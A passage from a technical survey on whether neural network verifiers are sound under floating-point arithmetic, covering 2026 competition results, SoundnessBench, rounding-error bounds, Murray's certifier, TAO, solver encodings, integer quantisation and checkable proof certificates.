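Even the reference environment is not completely fixed, because the organisers use the CPU of whichever machine type each team chose. The 2026 teams chose two types, which could give different results. Schlögl and colleagues found such differences between the machines they compared.

### The 2026 results

The table shows the main-track standings. The last column comes from Ladner and colleagues' list "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The list omits tools with neither.

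| Place | Tool | Score | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | not listed |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | not listed |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | not listed |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | not listed |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | not listed |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 10 |
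| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 955 |

The last column includes penalties for correctly reporting a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, so it is not a count of false proofs. Agate is the clearest case. Its developer says a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid.

NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers. This concentration suggests a systematic cause, possibly the exact input check, since a tool that rounds the bounds of the input region to 32 bits can return an input slightly outside it. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, and NeuralSAT came second in 2025, so the new rules may well explain some of its penalties. But the published totals would look the same if NeuralSAT had reported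 false proofs.

Without the penalties on safeNLP and on the competition's version of SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

SuperSimple's 14 penalties all came from the SAT ReLU benchmark, which may be more sensitive to rounding. Its networks encode logical formulas, and the organisers know in advance which formulas have a solution. A counterexample is a solution in which every input is 0 or 1. To enforce this, the network has an output that is positive for any other input, and the property requires that output to be at most zero. A valid counterexample puts that output exactly at the limit, with no margin for rounding error.

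For example, a network could use x − ReLU(2x − 1), which for x between 0 and 1 is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. CROWN replaces the ReLU with its upper line, x, and gets a lower bound of exactly 0. If rounding turns this bound into 10^-8, or if the program treats 0 as positive, the verifier wrongly concludes that no solution exists. SuperSimple computes its bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, so this could have happened, but the results don't show whether it did.

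A low penalty count is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox runs a network on many sample inputs, searches for the extreme outputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these proofs unsound. The competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them and penalised it only twice in all.

### A clean record on SoundnessBench

The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. It has 60 problems on two networks, some with counterexamples hard for attacks to find.

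| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 88.3% |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 98.3% |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 35.0% |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 23.3% |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 23.3% |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 18.3% |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 45.0% |

α,β-CROWN solved the most problems but came second on points because of its single penalty. The table doesn't show whether that was a false proof or an invalid counterexample, and the same is true of NeuralSAT's eight penalties.

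Vibecheck's lack of penalties is the most informative, because it solved 53 of the 60 problems. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so bugs were an obvious concern. It received no penalties on this benchmark or any other in the main track, which is good evidence that it has no large bug in the functions the benchmarks use. PyRAT's record is weaker evidence because it left 39 problems unsolved, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

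None of this is strong evidence about practical soundness. In two of the original SoundnessBench networks, Zhou and colleagues found that the planted points lie an average of about 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly labelled input. The 32-bit false proofs that Murray found near the decision boundary involved distances over a hundred times smaller. Rounding in a 32-bit verifier is therefore unlikely to hide a planted counterexample, and a verifier that ignores rounding can pass. The environment-triggered networks test the opposite case, where the program may work as designed and only the arithmetic differs.

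The benchmark can miss large bugs too. Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking the input region and the bounds on hidden neurons. On the four networks they tried, neither verifier reported a false proof until the reduction reached 26 to 50 percent. They also made the verifiers discard random subproblems during branch and bound, and the first false proof appeared only when the verifiers discarded 38 to 45 percent of them.

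These thresholds are surprisingly high. Every planted point changes each input value by at least 98 percent of the permitted amount, so shrinking the region by just over 2 percent excludes the point. The verifiers probably failed to report a proof because the rest of the region was too hard to verify, which gave them the same accidental protection that CROWN had on darkened images. A rounding error usually changes a bound by far less than 26 percent, so these networks would almost never reveal one.

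### Comparing bounds with actual runs

A test that checks only the final answer misses any wrong bound that doesn't change it. *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (Liu and Sui, 2026) proposes a more direct check, and ACT, the verifier from Sui's group at the University of New South Wales, includes it. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the results are consistent with the verifier's bounds, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

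For example, suppose a bug makes the verifier report that a + b lies between 0 and 1.5 in the small network from earlier. Running the network with both inputs equal to 1 gives a = 2 and b = 0, so a + b is 2 and the bound must be wrong. This check requires no counterexample to the property, and it shows where in the network the error appears. It could plausibly have exposed the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA without any specially trained networks.

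The result is harder to interpret for rounding errors. If a run computed a + b as 2.0000001 and the verifier's upper bound was 2, the bound could be correct for the real-number model and wrong only for that run. Ignoring differences this small would avoid false alarms about bugs but would also hide failures of practical soundness. Sampling also covers only some inputs in one deployment environment, so it can reveal a wrong bound but can't show that all the bounds are right.

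On the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample, so none of ACT's proofs could incur a penalty. The proofs may all be correct, but Marabou's false proofs in 2023 looked equally convincing. Machine-checkable proofs, which the organisers hope to require eventually, would let others check such results without finding a counterexample.

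## Methods that cover the arithmetic a deployed network uses

A verifier can achieve practical soundness by bounding the network's rounding errors for every order of addition, by modeling the specific order the machine uses, or by encoding the rounding as constraints for a general-purpose solver. Developers can also avoid most of the problem by converting the network to integer arithmetic.

| Route | What it assumes | What the proof covers | Main cost |
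|---|---|---|---|
| Error bounds for every order | a known format, standard rounding, no overflow | every order of addition | useless for long sums in 16-bit formats |
| Bounds along one known order | the exact format and order | that environment only | slower inference, or loose interval bounds |
| Encoding the rounding for a solver | a full description of the arithmetic | the arithmetic described | works only for small networks |
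| Integer arithmetic | a network converted to integers | every order, if nothing overflows | the network itself changes |

### Error bounds for every order

However a machine groups a sum of n numbers, each number goes through at most n − 1 additions. Each addition multiplies its result by some factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The computed sum is therefore the exact sum of slightly altered numbers, each altered by at most n − 1 such factors. This gives

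|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

as long as (n − 1)u is below 1. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, use the bound in this form. The γₙ that Murray uses is a slightly tighter version for sums of products, with one extra rounding for the multiplication.

The Order3 sum, on which all ten verifier configurations failed, has 514 terms: 512 ones, ω and −ω. In 64-bit arithmetic u is 2^-53 and the absolute values add up to just over 2^54, so the bound is about 513 × 2 = 1,026. The exact sum is 512, so every order of addition must give a result between about −514 and 1,538. That range contains 0, so a verifier using this bound would have passed. The bound is about twice the error of 512 that a machine makes when it starts with ω.

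The allowance is much smaller with ordinary weights. Take a neuron with 100 inputs, all close to 1, and weights of about 0.1 with mixed signs. The absolute values of the products add up to 10, and the error is at most 0.00006 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10^-13 in 64-bit. Both errors are small compared with a margin of 2.7 between two classes. The same neuron could be off by 0.5 in float16 and by 4.8 in bfloat16.

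The bound does not apply once a number overflows. The largest number in float16 is about 65,500, so evaluating 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 from left to right gives infinity, while 60,000 − 60,000 + 60,000 gives the right answer. The bound also does not cover Winograd convolution, which adds transformed numbers that can be larger than the original products, or hardware that mixes precisions. If a GPU keeps only 10 significand bits of each input, it can introduce an error of about one part in a thousand before the first addition, far more than a verifier that assumes 32-bit arithmetic would allow for. The bound still holds for fused multiply-adds, because they round less often than it allows for.

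### Murray's certifier

Murray built a working certifier from these bounds. It starts from Tobler and colleagues' check that the margin exceeds Lε, where L limits how fast the margin can change. The deployed network has no useful L, because rounding can change an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the real-number model and separately bounds how much the deployed network's outputs can differ from that model's.

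The certifier goes forward through the layers. Let D be a bound on the error in a layer's input, measured as a Euclidean length, and r a bound on the length of the exact input. The error in the output is then at most

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) · D + κ‖|W|‖ · r,

plus small terms for the bias and for numbers near zero. Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector, ‖|W|‖ is the same factor after every negative weight becomes positive, and κ is (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1 for a layer with n inputs. The first part is the old error after the layer has magnified it, and the second is new rounding error. ReLU adds nothing and can't magnify an error.

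Suppose a network has eight layers of 128 neurons, with ‖W‖ = 1, ‖|W|‖ = 4 and r = 10 throughout. In 32-bit arithmetic, each layer adds an error of about 0.0003, for a total of roughly 0.0025. In float16, each layer adds 2.6 and increases the error from earlier layers by a quarter, so the total exceeds 50, which is larger than any plausible margin.

The certifier works through the network layer by layer, starting from the input, which has no error. At each layer, it first uses the previous layer's error bound to check that nothing can overflow, then uses the formula to bound the current layer's error.

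At the end, the certifier accepts an image if, for every competing class,

computed margin at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the error in the margin at x and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the region. The computed margin at x may be too high by E₁, the real-number margin can then fall by Lε, and the running network at the other input may come out lower by a further E₂. With a margin of 2.7, L = 4 and ε = 0.3, the real-number check has 1.5 to spare. Errors of 0.1 and 0.12 would leave 1.28, but two errors of 0.8 would sink the certificate.

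Murray's theorem guarantees that for every representable input within ε of x, the network runs without overflow and gives x's class a strictly higher score than any other. Murray checked the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. AI tools did much of the drafting, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. The machine-checked proof assumes one sequential order of addition. The extension to every order relies on the classical argument above, which is well understood but has not been checked in Rocq as part of this work.

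The program that issues certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python and has not itself been formally verified. Its real-number part exactly reproduces the output of Tobler and colleagues' verified program on three image classifiers, but this comparison doesn't test the new floating-point part. Murray tested that part on the known false certificates, including those for networks with huge biases, and it rejected all of them.

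The next table shows verified robust accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a particle physics task in which each example is a set of 28 measurements instead of an image. The last two columns show how much of each tool's real-number result remains once the tool accounts for 32-bit rounding. In those columns, the GPUPoly figures come from the version with 64-bit analysis, which favors GPUPoly because it undercounts the rounding errors.

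| Classifier | No rounding allowance | Worst-case bounds | With measurements | Kept by Murray's certifier | Kept by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 99.4% | 35.4% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 99.5% | 70.0% |
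| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 98.3% | 1.3% |
| Physics data (HIGGS) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 98.9% | not tested |

The measurements come from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. The measured difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit runs at x, plus the tiny error bound for the 64-bit run, replaces the worst-case error at x. The 64-bit run also shows how large the activations are, which usually allows a much smaller r. These measurements don't limit the guarantee to one machine, because they only bound quantities in the real-number model. The bound for the other inputs still holds for any evaluation order.

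Allowing for rounding reduces the share of certified images by 27.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.16 points on the 62-class character dataset. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so size doesn't explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which is 207 times the certified distance for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the characters. The L for CIFAR-10 also seems loose, which left many images with little margin even before allowing for rounding. Wider networks also lose somewhat more. On HIGGS, going from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 points, and measurements reduced it to at most 1.4.

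Like GPUPoly, Murray's certifier loses no certifications in 64-bit arithmetic but cannot certify any inputs in float16. It does not attempt the CIFAR-10 network in float16 because the standard rounding-error bound requires the number of inputs times the unit roundoff to be below 1, and with 3,072 inputs that product is 1.5.

At 32 bits, Murray's certifier keeps more of its proofs than GPUPoly because it subtracts a single quantity from the final margin instead of widening every product. It is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop CPU, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for GPUPoly on a data-centre GPU.

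The comparison isn't entirely even. Murray's networks were all trained with a method that keeps L small, which suits a certifier based on L, but GPUPoly's task was easier because the region it checked lies inside Murray's. Murray's program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, with no convolutions and no activation functions that introduce rounding error, such as tanh. Within those limits, its results are the best evidence so far that proofs can cover 32-bit arithmetic without losing most of their power.

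TensorFlow replaces results extremely close to zero with zero, which is easy to account for. Murray enlarges the allowance for tiny numbers from about 2^-150 to 2^-126 per operation in 32-bit arithmetic, and a certificate with the larger allowance holds whether or not the machine makes this replacement. This extension has been worked out on paper but not formalized in Rocq.

### Very deep networks

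Worst-case bounds on rounding error get much looser as networks grow. TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, avoids this problem in a different setting, where the goal is to check that a cloud provider ran the agreed model on a customer's input. Two GPUs can give slightly different answers even when both run the model correctly, so TAO accepts any result close enough to the expected one. It bounds the worst-case rounding error of each operation, such as one matrix product, but doesn't carry the errors forward, because the accumulated bound would be impractically loose for a deep model. When two parties disagree, they narrow the dispute to a single operation and check only that.

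Yao and colleagues found that differences between four types of GPU running transformers were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. They also tried to change models' predictions by adding a small error to each operation's result, within its bound. For BERT-large, a text model, this succeeded in 58.6 percent of attempts when the target class was among the closest. A verifier that allows all errors of that size could not prove the prediction for the unaltered input, let alone for a region around it. Every such attack failed on ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. This leaves some room for proofs about deep image networks, although failed attacks alone do not show that the predictions can't be changed.

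TAO also offers a probabilistic bound, which treats rounding errors as random and partly cancelling. For a sum of n terms, it replaces (n − 1)u with about 4u√(n − 1), and it holds with a probability of at least 99.93 percent if the assumption is right. This bound stopped all the attacks on BERT-large and left a success rate of at most 2.4 percent on Qwen3-8B, a language model. But it is unsafe for verifying a network from an untrusted source, because somebody can choose the numbers so that the rounding errors all have the same sign. Order3 is a sum with numbers chosen this way. The bound allows it an error of about 181, which gives a range of 331 to 693, but a machine that starts with ω gets 0.

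TAO relies most on thresholds measured on 50 inputs per model, with a safety factor of three. These thresholds stopped every attack and never flagged an honest run. They are good at catching a provider who swaps in a cheaper model, but they do not bound what an unmeasured machine or input can produce.

### Fixing the order of addition

If the order of operations is known, the verifier can avoid most of this pessimism. Interval bounds with outward rounding contain the deployed network's result if they are computed with the network's own expression trees and number format, as Szász and colleagues proved for sums. The developer then has to fix the number format, rounding mode, library version, convolution algorithm and batch size, or use software whose order of operations doesn't depend on batch size.

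Yao and colleagues reject deterministic execution for cloud services because it means giving up the chip makers' optimised libraries, redesigning parallel sums by hand, and restricting hardware built for flexible scheduling to one schedule. These objections matter less for a small network on one embedded processor. All 64 CPU-only machines that Schlögl and colleagues tested reproduced their own results exactly, and a plain loop in a fixed program may be fast enough.

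Plain intervals give loose bounds, though, and DeepPoly's back-substitution doesn't follow the steps the network computes. It may be better to use a tight verifier for the real-number model and use the known order of operations only to bound the rounding errors.

Knowing the order of the additions can make that bound much smaller. A balanced tree adds numbers in pairs, then repeatedly adds the results in pairs, so each of 1,024 numbers goes through only 10 additions instead of up to 1,023, and the relative error bound shrinks about a hundredfold. For the 3,072-input layer that Murray's certifier does not certify in float16, a balanced tree needs 12 additions per term and one multiplication, and 13u is only about 0.006. Many accelerators reduce the error further by multiplying float16 numbers and adding the products in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray names this as future work that would extend sound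 certification to the formats with the largest rounding errors.

### Describing the rounding to a solver

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, add rounding to the mixed-integer approach. They replace each floating-point operation with an interval of real numbers that contains its possible results, and give the resulting network to a mixed-integer solver. For example, a rounded product of w and x lies between (1 − u)wx and (1 + u)wx, so the solver can treat it as an exact product with a slightly uncertain weight and does not have to model floating-point arithmetic.

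Their tool, FMIPVerify, offers a sound alternative to MIPVerify's model of the network. Whether a particular proof is sound also depends on the solver, since an ordinary mixed-integer solver's tolerances and rounding errors can make the proof unsound even when the encoding is correct. The tool is also limited by network and image size. According to Murray, its evaluation used images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

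Another option is to give a general-purpose software verifier the network as a C program, as Manino and colleagues did with their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Its 912 programs range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and each has a known answer. The researchers built the answer into some programs, and for small functions they tried every input, which is feasible because there are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers.

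The tools reached few verdicts, and roughly one in five of those was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. One possible cause was the C mathematics library, because the language doesn't specify exactly how functions such as tanh round. Manino and colleagues therefore supplied explicit code for those functions from two existing libraries, one of them with formally verified algorithms, but this made almost no difference.

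The tools are improving, but unevenly. An earlier version of the benchmark led to large gains between 2023 and 2024, while the 2025 release had a smaller effect. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is now part of the annual software verification competition, which gives developers a reason to keep working on it. For now, the tools suit single layers and activation functions rather than whole image classifiers. They can find faults such as SoftSign's failure to keep increasing.

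### Networks that use integers

Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In 32-bit integers, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 however the terms are grouped. Developers already often quantise networks, converting them to 8-bit integers, so that they run faster and use less memory. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 2^14 in magnitude, so a 32-bit total can add up about 130,000 of them without overflowing, which is more than almost any layer needs.

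Some rounding remains, because the network has to scale each sum back to 8 bits, which discards digits. But this happens once per neuron instead of once per addition, and a verifier can model it exactly if it knows the rounding rule. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, do this for processors that support only integer arithmetic. They translate the bit-by-bit behaviour of the quantised network into a mixed-integer problem, so the proof applies to the numbers the processor computes. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, use bound propagation and a gradient-based search for counterexamples to speed up verification. They report better scalability than earlier methods on image networks quantised with PyTorch.

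A quantised network is a different function from the one the developer trained, and it may be less accurate. Rounding a weight to 8 bits changes it far more than any 32-bit rounding error does, so a proof about the original network provides little information about the quantised one. The verifier has to start from the integer weights. Some systems described as quantised store weights as integers to save memory but convert them back to floating point before multiplying, so all the earlier floating-point problems apply to them too.

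Integer arithmetic looks like the cleanest solution for a developer who controls both the training and the hardware, but it doesn't help someone who has to verify a 32-bit floating-point network without changing it.

### Checking proofs instead of trusting verifiers

The verifier's own rounding errors or bugs may also make its result wrong. Formally verifying a large, heavily optimised program is nearly impossible, so some verifiers produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The verifier can then use any arithmetic, because the checker rejects the certificate if rounding errors have made it invalid.

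*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* has an example short enough to check by hand. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) takes two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4), and the claim that 1/2 − z₁ − z₂ is never negative. The usual upper line for ReLU gives z₁ ≤ x₁/4 and z₂ ≤ x₂/4. The proof then comes down to one identity:

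1/2 − z₁ − z₂ = (x₁/4 − z₁) + (x₂/4 − z₂) + (1 − x₁)/4 + (1 − x₂)/4.

None of the four terms on the right can be negative. The certificate only has to list the multipliers 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/4, and a checker can confirm the identity with exact fractions. The checker doesn't have to find good multipliers, which is the hard part.

A certificate should give the checker the stored weights, written as exact fractions. Suppose the constants were 9/10 and 1/5 instead of 3/4 and 1/2. The same argument works, with multipliers of 1/10, and the claim is still true. But 32-bit arithmetic can't store 9/10 or 1/5 exactly, and with the stored values the output at x₁ = x₂ = 1 is about −4.5 × 10^-8. The error comes entirely from storing the constants, since no operation in that calculation rounds anything.

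With branch and bound, the certificate becomes a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes Marabou's version, in which each internal node records a split and each leaf has a list of multipliers. These multipliers combine the network's linear equations into one that would require 0 to be negative, so no counterexample can exist at that leaf. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the tree can be enormous, since the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

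Marabou's own checker is also subject to rounding error, because it is a C++ program that computes in floating point, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a replacement written in Imandra, a language in which people can both run code and prove things about it. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if it accepts a certificate, the stated problem has no solution. It took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking, which seems acceptable for a proof someone intends to rely on. However, it covers only piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, so it couldn't have checked Marabou's false proofs about vision transformers.

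*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the whole network inside the proof assistant Lean. The same definition can be interpreted as a function on real numbers, a 32-bit floating-point computation, or a calculation with intervals. Using a single definition removes the risky conversion between the program a developer runs and the file a verifier reads. Outside solvers can suggest certificates, but Lean has to check them.

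According to LeanDojo's *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta*, the checker's documentation, Lean checks an α,β-CROWN certificate by recomputing each neuron's linear bounds in floating point, and accepts the certificate if the two sets of bounds agree within a small tolerance. This would probably have caught the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, which gave plainly wrong bounds. But it can't rule out a rounding error smaller than the tolerance, or one that both programs make in the same way.

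Marabou's certificates cover only real-number arithmetic, even if the checker is perfect. To cover the deployed network, a certificate would also need a checked bound on that network's rounding errors. TorchLean defines both the real-number and the 32-bit meaning of a network, so it is well suited to both proofs. But George and colleagues treat the GPU code that does the fast arithmetic as an outside component without a proof, and the order of addition varies in that code.

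### Constraint programming

JET, the solver from *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, is designed to make the verifier itself sound on a GPU. It writes every layer as equations, adds the condition a counterexample would have to meet, and gives each variable an interval. It then narrows the intervals by working through the equations in both directions, always rounding outwards. If an interval becomes empty, that part of the input region contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET tests the midpoint, halves the widest input interval and repeats the process until the pieces are narrower than 10^-6. Unlike a mixed-integer encoding, it needs no extra binary variable for each ReLU.

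The researchers compared JET with four other verifiers on nine problems from the SAT ReLU benchmark, with five minutes per problem. They switched off the attacks that normally run first to find counterexamples, so that the result depended on the bounds or the solver.

| Verifier | Hardware | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
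| NeuralSAT | CPU and GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | CPU, rounding outwards | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | CPU and GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs, and nobody had designed these networks to react to rounding. α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on SAT ReLU in the 2025 competition, where it ran with its attacks switched on and used a mixed-integer solver. That suggests the attacks can hide unsound bounds. Rounding is a likely cause of the false proofs, since valid counterexamples on this benchmark lie exactly at the limit, but the experiment doesn't rule out a program that treats zero as positive.

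PyRAT comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its GPU version was wrong on two problems, while its CPU version, which rounds outward, was wrong on none. But the CPU version timed out on both of those problems, partly because repeatedly switching the processor's rounding mode is slow.

JET gave no wrong answers, but it gave only two correct ones. Both were counterexamples, and it completed no proofs. Its bounds are plain intervals, which are loose, and it breaks each long sum into many small equations, which makes the problem grow quickly. Its developers plan to try tighter bounds and a more compact way of splitting the sums.

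Faster proofs would still apply only to the real-number model, and JET's backward steps make this hard to change. Suppose a layer computes h = x + 2^24, the input x is 1, and a counterexample needs h to be at most 2^24. 32-bit arithmetic rounds h to exactly 2^24, so the counterexample occurs in the deployed network. JET works backwards from h ≤ 2^24 to x ≤ 0, which contradicts x = 1, so it discards the input. Outward rounding doesn't help, because the subtraction is exact. Covering the deployed network would require a rounding allowance in each equation, so that h could differ slightly from x + 2^24.
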